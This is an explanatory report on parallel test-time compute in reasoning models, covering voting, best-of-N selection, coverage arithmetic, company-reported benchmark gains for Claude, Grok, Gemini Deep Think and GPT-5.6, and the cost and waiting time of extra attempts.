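# Reported gains from parallel test-time compute in frontier reasoning systems

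## What is parallel test-time compute, and how do many attempts become one answer?

Parallel test-time compute means running an AI model several times on one question and combining the runs into a single answer. AI companies use it to report higher scores on benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, and some sell it as a premium setting. The gain depends on whether any run reaches the right answer and whether the system can pick out that run without already knowing the answer.

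The systems in this report are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before giving a final answer. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and it produces them one at a time. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while it answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. An attempt is one complete run on a question, from the first reasoning token to the final answer.

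A developer can spend more test-time compute sequentially, by extending or revising a single attempt so that each step builds on the last, or in parallel, by running several attempts at once. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) makes the same distinction for Claude models, between "serial" and "parallel" compute. The practical difference is waiting time, because ten attempts run side by side take about as long as the slowest one, while making a single chain of reasoning ten times longer makes the wait roughly ten times longer.

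Attempts at the same question differ because the output is partly random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At zero, it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so repeated attempts are nearly identical. Above zero, two attempts eventually draw different tokens, and because each token depends on the ones before it, they can end in different answers.

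*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting over sampled attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied repeated sampling in its own right, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The programming system AlphaCode had already sampled up to a million.

### Ways of combining attempts

The simplest rule is the majority vote, which picks the final answer that the most attempts gave, even if fewer than half gave it. Voting compares only final answers, so it suits questions that end in a number or a letter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Wang and colleagues raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 attempts. When they weighted each vote by the probability the model had given that attempt, adjusted for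 length, the score was 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its attempts.

Best-of-N uses a separate model, usually called a reward model, to score each attempt, and the system submits the one with the highest score instead of taking a vote. Anthropic used a learned scoring model in this way for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 84.8% on GPQA, a science benchmark. A good scorer can select a right answer that only one attempt found, which a vote cannot do, but a poor one can reject a right answer that most attempts agreed on.

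Weighted voting combines the two by adding up the scores of all attempts that gave the same answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found it consistently better than plain voting on mathematics problems. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) found it worse than plain voting on four mathematics contests when the models reasoned at length, but mostly better when they didn't. So a scorer seems to help more when the attempts are weaker.

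A model can also read all the attempts before answering. Some systems ask it to choose one attempt, while others let it write a new solution. Zhao and colleagues prompted a model to write a new solution by fixing mistakes and combining useful ideas, and told it that any, all or none of the attempts may be correct. They trained a small model, AggLM, on this task with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its final answer was right. For training, they kept every case in which the most common answer was wrong and added half as many easy cases. The table gives their results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, with eight attempts per question by Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

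| Score on AIME 2025 (%) | 1.7B, no long reasoning | 1.7B, long reasoning | 8B, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.0 | 35.7 | 69.3 |
| Majority vote | 15.4 | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Best-of-8, 72B scoring model | 18.6 | 40.4 | 69.6 |
| Untrained 1.7B model reads all eight | 17.8 | 44.9 | 76.7 |
| AggLM reads all eight | 19.8 | 50.0 | 79.7 |
| At least one of eight is right | 24.5 | 61.4 | 83.5 |

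For the strongest model, the 72-billion-parameter scorer added 0.3 points, while simply counting votes added 9.4. AggLM scored highest in every column, but its lead over vote counting shrank to one point with the 8B model. The contest has only 30 questions, so a one-point lead is less than a third of a question, averaged over many sets of attempts.

Voting is awkward for code because two correct programs rarely match word for word. Instead, a system can run the candidate programs and submit the one that passes the most tests. The same idea works on some puzzles. The system in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) generates candidate programs and checks each one against the puzzle's worked examples.

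It is fair to select among attempts using the example tests printed in the problem statement, since anyone facing the problem has them, but not using the hidden tests that grade the benchmark. In the best-known result of Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from solving 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt to 56% with 250. They checked the candidates with the same test suites that decide the benchmark score. The 56% is therefore the share of issues for which at least one of the 250 attempts passed, and a user without those tests would still have to find the passing one. The test suites were also unreliable for 11.3% of the issues, giving inconsistent results when rerun on the same code.

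Some commercial systems let the runs communicate. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, described Grok 4 Heavy as a group of agents (model runs that can act and use tools) that work independently and then compare notes. In remarks reported in *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* (Glover, 2025), he said that often only one agent finds the trick and then shares it with the others. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) gives less detail, stating that parallel test-time compute "allows Grok to consider multiple hypotheses at once." Neither source explains how the system arrives at the final answer.

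OpenAI's version relies more on division of labor. Its *Multi-agent* documentation describes a root agent that starts subagents, gives each a task, exchanges messages with them and writes the final answer. The ultra setting of GPT-5.6 works this way too, according to OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026). In one of the documentation's examples, three agents split a code review, with one looking for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests.

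Voting, best-of-N and selection by tests all start from independent attempts at one question. Having a model read the attempts also starts this way, but adds another run that does its own reasoning. Agents that share their work are independent only until they start sharing, and agents that divide a task don't make alternative attempts at it. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls repeated attempts "trial" parallelism, where any one branch might succeed, and divided work "subtask" parallelism, where every branch is necessary. It found both within single reasoning traces. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, trials made up 65.5% of the steps that DeepSeek-V4 could have run in parallel. OpenAI recommends its multi-agent feature both for separate components of a task and for separate approaches to the same problem, so a score from such a system can reflect both patterns,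 not just repeated attempts.

### Coverage and selection

Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of questions on which at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt at a question is independently correct with probability p, coverage on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Researchers usually estimate coverage from a larger pool of M attempts per question. If c of those are correct, a random group of N contains at least one correct attempt with probability 1 − C(M − c, N)/C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Brown and colleagues average this probability over all questions.

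Whenever the submitted answer is one of the attempts, the following identity holds:

final accuracy = coverage × the chance that the system selects a correct attempt when there is one

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, rightly call this elementary accounting, but it shows where a system loses points. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing accuracy by coverage shows that the chance of selecting a correct attempt when there was one fell from about 49% to 42%. The extra attempts did find correct answers, but these were too rare for the selection rules to pick out.

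Coverage can also overstate a model's ability. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time. High pass@N on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve the questions, and is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy that selection could achieve.

The identity fails when a model reads the attempts and writes a new answer, because that answer can be right even when every attempt was wrong. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, tested this with groups of eight wrong attempts. Coverage and majority-vote accuracy were both zero, but a Qwen3-4B model that read the attempts and reasoned about them scored 32.9% on AIME 2025. Some of that score may come from the model solving the problems afresh, since it scored 71.7% on the benchmark when it reasoned alone.

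### When voting helps

A vote can leave the score unchanged even when the attempts nearly always contain the right answer. Suppose, for example, that every question has two possible answers, and that an attempt is right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. One attempt then scores 50% overall.

With a vote of five, the chance that at least three attempts are right is 68.3% on the first half and 31.7% on the second. The average is still 50% because the gain on the first half equals the loss on the second. Coverage at five is 95.6%, so by the identity the vote selects a correct attempt only 52.3% of the time when at least one exists.

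The result changes if the questions in the second half have four options instead of two. An attempt is still right 40% of the time, but each of the three wrong options is now chosen 20% of the time. At least three of five attempts are right 31.7% of the time, as before. The vote improves in the 34.6% of cases where exactly two attempts are right, which it always lost when there was only one wrong option. The three wrong votes now go to three different options in 2/9 of these cases, and the right answer wins outright. In another 2/3, two wrong votes agree and a coin flip settles the tie. The right answer therefore wins 5/9 of these cases, which adds 19.2 points and brings the vote's accuracy to 50.9%.

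| Type of question | One attempt | Vote of five | Coverage at five | Vote with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, right 60% of the time | 60% | 68.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Two options, right 40% of the time | 40% | 31.7% | 92.2% | 0% |
| Four options, right 40%, wrong 20/20/20 | 40% | 50.9% | 92.2% | 100% |

With the second half changed in this way, a vote over five attempts scores 59.6% on the whole set, against 50% for one attempt. The only change is that the wrong answers no longer match one another, so the single-attempt score and coverage are the same as before.

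The last column follows from a theorem by Wu, Sun and colleagues. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of voting equals the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The original set therefore stays at 50% however many attempts the system makes, and the changed set climbs to 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a steady rise in accuracy with N as a property of voting, but the second row of the table is a counterexample. When the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more attempts make voting more likely to select it.

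The number of attempts a vote needs to reliably return the most common answer depends on that answer's margin over the runner-up. According to *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), with K attempts, A possible answers and a margin of γ, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2). For the four-option questions above, where the margin is 20 percentage points, this bound guarantees a probability of 95% at 205 attempts, though the true number needed is lower. The number of attempts the bound requires grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 2 points would require a hundred times as many.

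### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks recur in the results that companies report.

- GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, a set of hard four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers.
- Humanity's Last Exam is a test that nearly 1,000 experts wrote across more than 100 disciplines, according to Scientific American; some of its questions include images.
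- ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzle sets, numbered 1 to 3, that test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule and apply it.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues from GitHub that human reviewers checked; the model edits the code, and the project's tests grade the result.
- Terminal-Bench sets tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line, and grades the state in which the agent leaves the system.
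- BrowseComp asks for obscure facts that an agent has to find by searching the web.

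## How large are the gains that AI companies report?

Companies that run the same model in parallel usually report gains of 1 to 8 percentage points. Google reports gains of up to 67 points for Deep Think, but it gave one version extra training and may have built another on a newer model than the one it used for comparison.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The best-documented case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. According to Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI*, the model scored 78.2% on GPQA Diamond with a single attempt in extended thinking mode, which lets it reason at length before it answers. Anthropic then used the compute of 256 independent attempts on each question, with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and chose the answer with a learned scoring model. This raised the score to 84.8%, a gain of about 13 questions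 out of 198.

The system scored 96.5% in physics. At that rate it would miss only seven questions even if all 198 were in physics, so at least 23 of its roughly 30 errors were in biology and chemistry.

Anthropic plotted three curves against the number of attempts, N: the accuracy of a majority vote, the accuracy of the scoring model's choice, and coverage, or pass@N. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) stresses that the coverage curve is not an actual evaluation result. A real system could achieve the scores on the two lower curves.

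The scoring model kept improving the result past the point where majority voting leveled off. Some of the 6.6 points may therefore come from this second trained model and not from the repeated attempts alone.

The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. xAI's Grok 3 beta scored 84.6% on the same test, almost the same as Claude's score, but *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* notes that this came from a majority vote over 64 attempts. Neither score is what a user would get from one attempt, and Anthropic did not include parallel compute in the product it released.

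The gain was much larger on AIME 2024. *Anthropic brings ‘extended thinking’ to Claude* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the score rose from 61.3% to 80.0%, or between five and six more problems out of 30. The starting score was lower, which left more room for improvement, and wrong whole-number answers are less likely to coincide than wrong answers to a four-option question. Even with parallel compute, the score was below the 87.3% that OpenAI's o3-mini reached at its high-effort setting.

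Buntz reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and 70.3% with a custom scaffold (the software around the model). These scores cover different sets of tasks. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports scores of 63.7% and 70.3% on the same 489 of the 500 tasks. The gain from this parallel system is therefore 6.6 points, not the 8 points that Buntz's figures suggest.

Anthropic's *Claude 4* describes how the company produces its "high compute" scores on this benchmark. The system samples several patches for each issue and discards any that break the visible regression tests, which are the project's own checks that existing features still work. A patch can pass these tests without fixing the issue, so an internal scoring model then chooses among the remaining patches. Neither step uses the hidden tests that determine the benchmark score. Anthropic does not say how many patches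 it samples per issue.

With this procedure, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 77.2% over Anthropic's ten trials without it and scored 82% with it, according to R&D World. Sonnet 4 with parallel attempts scored three points higher than Sonnet 4.5 without them, though Anthropic also changed the prompt between the two.

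### The reported pairs

The table also includes the scores that xAI reported for Grok 4 and scores from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, and from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The last column is the gain divided by 100% minus the starting score. For the olympiads, which award partial credit, this is the share of lost marks that the system recovered.

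| System | Benchmark | Without (%) | With (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel | GPQA Diamond | 78.2 | 84.8 | 6.6 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel | AIME 2024 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 18.7 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel | SWE-bench Verified, 489 tasks | 63.7 | 70.3 | 6.6 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4, parallel | SWE-bench Verified | 72.5 | 79.4 | 6.9 | 25 |
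| Claude Sonnet 4, parallel | SWE-bench Verified | 72.7 | 80.2 | 7.5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, parallel | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 82.0 | 4.8 | 21 |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Humanity's Last Exam, tools | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.8 | 9 |
| Grok 4 Heavy | GPQA | 87.5 | 88.9 | 1.4 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 3.1 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | BrowseComp | 90.4 | 92.2 | 1.8 | 19 |
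| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2 | 74.3 | 3.1 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 21.6 | 34.8 | 13.2 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 11.2 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | LiveCodeBench v6 | 74.2 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Math Olympiad 2025 | 31.6 | 60.7 | 29.1 | 43 |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1 | 84.6 | 53.5 | 78 |
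| Deep Think, February 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5 | 48.4 | 10.9 | 17 |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, tools | 45.8 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 14 |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | MMMU-Pro | 81.0 | 81.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | Math Olympiad 2025 | 14.3 | 81.5 | 67.2 | 78 |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 76.3 | 87.7 | 11.4 | 48 |
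| Deep Think, February 2026 | Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 69.6 | 82.8 | 13.2 | 43 |

SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can demonstrate security flaws in complex software, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and MMMU-Pro tests understanding of images together with text.

The median gain is 13.2 points in the table's eleven Deep Think rows and 5.8 points in the other eleven. Some of that difference may come from the choice of benchmarks. Grok 4 Heavy and Deep Think share only one test in the table under similar conditions, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Grok 4 Heavy gained 5.8 points and Deep Think gained 7.6.

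### What else changed

Google trained Gemini 2.5 Deep Think differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind says it used new reinforcement learning techniques that draw on more multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave the model a curated set of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. The gains on AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad are therefore especially hard to attribute to parallel thinking. A fair test would run the same model with parallel thinking switched off, but the published scores don't include one.

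The olympiad comparison may also understate the gain, because its baseline already included selection among 32 attempts. Google took Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6% from a best-of-32 result on MathArena, a site that tests models on mathematics contests, while Deep Think's 60.7% came from single runs. The gain over one ordinary attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro could well be larger than 29.1 points.

In the February 2026 comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.3% on the same six olympiad problems, less than half its predecessor's score. The scoring method probably explains the lower score, since Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes an average over four runs instead of a best-of-32. The two Deep Think gains on this contest, 29.1 and 67.2 points, are therefore not comparable.

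It is also unclear which model the February 2026 version of Deep Think runs on. Google DeepMind now calls it Gemini 3.1 Deep Think and says it is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but compares it with Gemini 3 Pro. *Model Evaluation* calls it Gemini 3 Deep Think, as does The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*, which reported the same scores. If the February version already ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, part of the 53.5-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 comes from the upgrade from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro.

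By contrast, the gain on MMMU-Pro was only half a point. The Decoder takes this as a sign that the upgrade focused more on abstract reasoning than on visual processing. A simpler explanation may be that every attempt misreads the same image in the same way, so more attempts don't correct the error.

For the February figures on Humanity's Last Exam, Google ran Deep Think itself but took Gemini 3 Pro's score from Scale AI's leaderboard. The February results also include CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter physics, on which Deep Think scored 50.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 39.5%. The table omits these scores because they measure coverage: Google DeepMind counted a problem as solved if any of eight runs was correct.

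Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the figure xAI highlighted, and 44.4% on the full set. Grok 4 scored 38.6% on the full set, so the gain on matching questions is 5.8 points. Subtracting Grok 4's full-set score from Heavy's text-only score gives 12.1 points, about twice the matching gain. If the GPQA scores are for the Diamond set, the 1.4-point gain there is about three questions and could easily be chance.

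The GPT-5.6 comparison uses the same model on both sides, but the four agents of the ultra setting can divide a task as well as repeat it. In its preview of the model, OpenAI described ultra as using subagents "to accelerate complex work". An agent that handles one part of a long task may do it better because it has less to keep track of, which would raise the score without any selection among alternative attempts. The gain of 1.8 to 3.1 points is a fair measure of what the whole setting adds over one agent, but it doesn't show how much of that comes from repetition.

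OpenAI compared ultra with a single agent on only three of the roughly 40 evaluations it listed for GPT-5.6. The gains might be smaller on the other evaluations, or OpenAI might not have run ultra on them. OpenAI's text attributes the 92.2% on BrowseComp to "GPT‑5.6 Sol", but its table gives Sol 90.4% and ultra 92.2%.

The earliest commercial system of this kind, o1 pro mode, is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI introduced it in December 2024 as a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder" and said that it "thinks longer", but neither phrase mentions parallel attempts. Interconnects wrote that the best reporting pointed to some kind of search over parallel generations. If so, o1 pro may combine longer reasoning with several attempts, and we can't tell how much of its advantage over o1 comes from each.

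OpenAI reported that o1 pro did better than o1 in mathematics, science and coding, but it emphasized a reliability test that credits a model with a question only if it answers correctly in all four of four attempts. This measure favors systems that combine attempts. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question, it will be right four times in a row 65.6% of the time. A majority vote of five such attempts is right at least 99.1% of the time, so four votes in a row are all right at least 96.6% of the time. A gain of 9 points in ordinary accuracy thus becomes a gain of 31 points in reliability. The larger figure is a fair measure for someone who needs the same correct answer every time, but it isn't comparable to the gains in the table.

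### Gains near the ceiling

Gains in percentage points shrink as models improve, even if parallel attempts fix the same fraction of mistakes, because fewer mistakes remain. GPT-5.6 Sol starts at 90.4% on BrowseComp, so it can gain at most 9.6 points, while a system that starts at 38.6% can gain up to 61.4.

The share of errors removed corrects for this. Ultra gained 3.1 points on both Terminal-Bench and SEC-Bench Pro, but it removed 28% of the errors on Terminal-Bench and 11% on SEC-Bench Pro. The Terminal-Bench gain is the bigger improvement for someone who relies on the system, because it eliminates a larger share of failures.

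Measuring gains by the share of errors removed also has weaknesses. When scores are near 100%, the result depends on very few questions. The 93% reduction in errors on AIME 2025 corresponds to 3.4 problems out of 30. If the benchmark's answer key contains mistakes, some of the remaining "errors" can't be removed. When scores are low, the measure can make a large change look small. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think answered about 60% more of Humanity's Last Exam correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made only 17% fewer errors.

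Across four Anthropic models, the starting score on SWE-bench rose from 63.7% to 77.2%, while the share of errors that parallel compute removed went from 18% to 25%, 27% and then 21%. The share didn't fall steadily as the models improved, as it might have if the questions they still missed were increasingly those they got wrong every time.

Better models have since left little room for improvement on the older benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.6% on GPQA Diamond with one agent, almost ten points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored with the compute of 256 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score leaves only 5.4 points to gain, so a gain of 6.6 points is no longer possible. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI's *Archived Benchmark* (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, which leaves 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved.

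### Epoch AI's tests in mathematics

Most of these scores come from the companies that sell the systems. The most thorough outside test is *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Google commissioned the test, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

The main test was FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own set of 350 problems with short final answers, all but 12 of them private. Tiers 1–3 run from advanced undergraduate to early research level, and Tier 4 consists of 50 exceptionally hard research problems. Deep Think had no API through which programs could call it, so four evaluators entered every problem into the Gemini app by hand. They used one simple prompt and a single turn of conversation, and Deep Think could run code and search the web.

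When Deep Think failed to respond, the evaluators tried again up to ten times and stopped at the first response. The retries don't make the result a best-of-ten score, because they only replaced missing answers. Deep Think never responded to nine problems. The evaluators also accepted nine correct answers that didn't follow the requested format.

Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time. These scores measure the product's capability but do not isolate the effect of parallel thinking, because Epoch AI tests most other models with a different setup that requires an API.

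In smaller tests, the evaluators gave Deep Think two problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad ten times each, and it never produced a valid solution to either. One problem asks for a maximum value, which is 2, but nine of the ten runs answered 1. Each run had already used Deep Think's own parallel thinking, and a vote over all ten would still have been wrong. On the other problem, four runs gave the correct number, 3, with completely incorrect reasoning, and another four gave 2022. Deep Think also failed a grade-school question about loading flagstones onto trucks, which ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro gets wrong too.

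Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compared three systems of this kind on the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. GPT-5 Pro solved six (13%), Deep Think solved five, and Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer. The difference between GPT-5 Pro and Deep Think is not statistically significant. Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 Pro a second time, through its API, and the model again solved six problems. Four were the same as in the first run, so the two runs together solved eight (17%).

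Earlier models had collectively solved eight of the 48 problems. The three compute-intensive systems solved those eight and one more. This suggests that the extra compute mostly raised the chance of solving problems that earlier models could already solve.

The gains from giving a single ordinary model more attempts were similarly limited. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and ruled out a "gold mine" of problems that it would solve with 100 more attempts. Even when Epoch AI pooled its runs of many different models, it expected the share of problems solved at least once to level off below 70%. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 89% on Tiers 1–3 and 83% on Tier 4 of a revised version of the benchmark.

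## What do the gains cost?

The cost of parallel compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but the waiting time rises much less. In a 2024 test of an early version of OpenAI's o3, running 170 times as many attempts raised the score by 11.8 points, but it also raised the cost about 170-fold and the waiting time about elevenfold. Ordinary models have since passed that score at much lower prices.

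### Attempts, tokens, prices and dollars

A claim that one system costs "ten times as much" as another can refer to any of four quantities:

- the number of attempts per question
- the total number of tokens, which depends on how long the attempts are and includes any tokens a model uses to score or read them
- the price per token, which the seller sets
- the dollars per task, which is the number of tokens multiplied by their price

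ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives enough detail to compare all four. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested o3-preview, the early version of o3, on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It used two settings, as OpenAI directed.

| Per puzzle | Lower setting | Higher setting | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6 | 1,024 | 171 |
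| Tokens | 335,000 | 57 million | 170 |
| Assumed price per million tokens | $80 | $80 | 1 |
| Cost | $27 | $4,560 | 170 |
| Waiting time | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes | 11 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% | |

The extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so token use and dollar cost rose by about the same factor as the number of attempts.

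These multiples can differ when the prompt is long, because every attempt reads the same text. When GPT-5.6 Sol launched, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Storing a prompt for reuse cost 25% more than reading it once, and each later reading cost 90% less. At these prices, one attempt that reads 100,000 tokens of code and writes 10,000 tokens would cost $0.80. Ten attempts would cost about $4.08 if the last nine reused the stored prompt, or about five times as much as one attempt.

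Waiting time grows more slowly than cost because the attempts run in parallel, but the slowest of many attempts still tends to take longer than the slowest of a few. If running times followed an exponential distribution, in which most attempts are short and a few take several times the average, the slowest of N attempts would take 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N times the average. The wait would then triple, from 2.5 times the average for 6 attempts to 7.5 times for 1,024. The wait for o3-preview rose much more than that, perhaps because OpenAI couldn't run all 1,024 attempts at once or because combining them took time.

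The token counts for o3-preview are more reliable than the dollar figures. OpenAI never sold this version, so ARC Prize estimated its cost by multiplying the tokens by other models' prices. ARC Prize's original figure for running the lower setting on 400 public puzzles was $6,677, as quoted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024). ARC Prize later switched to o1-pro's price, which raised the figure to $66,772. At the o3-pro price it now uses, the same run would cost about $8,900.

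### What OpenAI charges for Pro models

OpenAI's Pro models use more compute than the ordinary versions, but the company doesn't disclose how much more. The table gives the standard prices from OpenAI's *Pricing*, in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15 / $60 | $150 / $600 | 10 |
| o3 | $2 / $8 | $20 / $80 | 10 |
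| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | $15 / $120 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | $21 / $168 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $30 / $180 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $30 / $180 | 6 |

The price multiple is a poor measure of compute because it changes whenever OpenAI reprices the ordinary model. On June 10, 2025, the day it released o3-pro, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the earlier price as $10 / $40, at which o3-pro would have cost twice as much as o3 instead of ten times as much. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, calls the repriced o3 the "same exact model—just cheaper" and credits more efficient serving software. Similarly, the multiple halved between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because OpenAI doubled the price of the ordinary model and left the Pro price alone.

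The bill depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor*, the list price doubled, but actual costs rose by less. The figures come from usage logs at OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. For inputs over 10,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's responses were 19 to 34% shorter than GPT-5.4's, which offset part of the price increase.

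Since GPT-5.6, Pro has been a mode that developers switch on for an ordinary model. OpenAI bills all the tokens used to produce the answer at the model's ordinary rate, so Pro costs more only because it uses more tokens. OpenRouter warns that a typical request in this mode costs several times more and takes much longer. OpenAI's current price list, *Flagship models*, gives a single standard price for GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 / $40, and lists no separate Pro version.

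This makes the cost easier to judge, because a developer can run the same tasks in both modes and compare the bills. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends this comparison, and advises against Pro mode for routine work or when the comparison shows no meaningful gain.

### The price of one more correct answer

At its lower compute setting, o3-preview cost $2,680 for 100 puzzles, or about $35 for each one it solved. The higher setting cost $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each additional one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

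Most of that money went on the three-quarters of puzzles that the lower setting had already solved, because the higher setting ran 1,024 attempts on each of those too. Rerunning only the puzzles that the lower setting got wrong would have cost about $9,400 per additional solution. But the system would first have to identify its wrong answers, which is much the same problem as choosing among attempts.

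GPT-5.4 is a more recent example. Aigazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings*, which draws on ARC Prize's data, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% at $1 to $2 per task and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3%. Pro's cost depends on how many tokens it used, but if both versions were billed for the same number, Pro would cost $12 to $24 per task at list price. Each additional task solved would then cost about $120 to $240, nearly 90 times what GPT-5.4 costs per task it solves.

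### Gains per doubling

Dividing each gain by the number of times the compute doubled gives another way to compare systems. ARC Prize reported a 172-fold increase in compute for o3-preview, which is 7.4 doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's GPQA score used 256 attempts, which is 8 doublings. The only figure for Grok 4 Heavy is Musk's statement at its July 2025 launch that it uses roughly ten times as much test-time compute. GPT-5.4 Pro's multiple is based on list prices, so its result is the gain per doubling of price rather than compute.

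| System | Benchmark | Gain (points) | Multiple | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 11.8 | 172 (compute) | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPQA Diamond | 6.6 | 256 (attempts) | 0.8 |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Humanity's Last Exam, tools | 5.8 | about 10 (compute) | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 9.3 | 12 (list price) | 2.6 |

The systems with smaller compute multiples gained more per doubling. This could be a coincidence, since the benchmarks differ, but it would also be expected if the early doublings help most.

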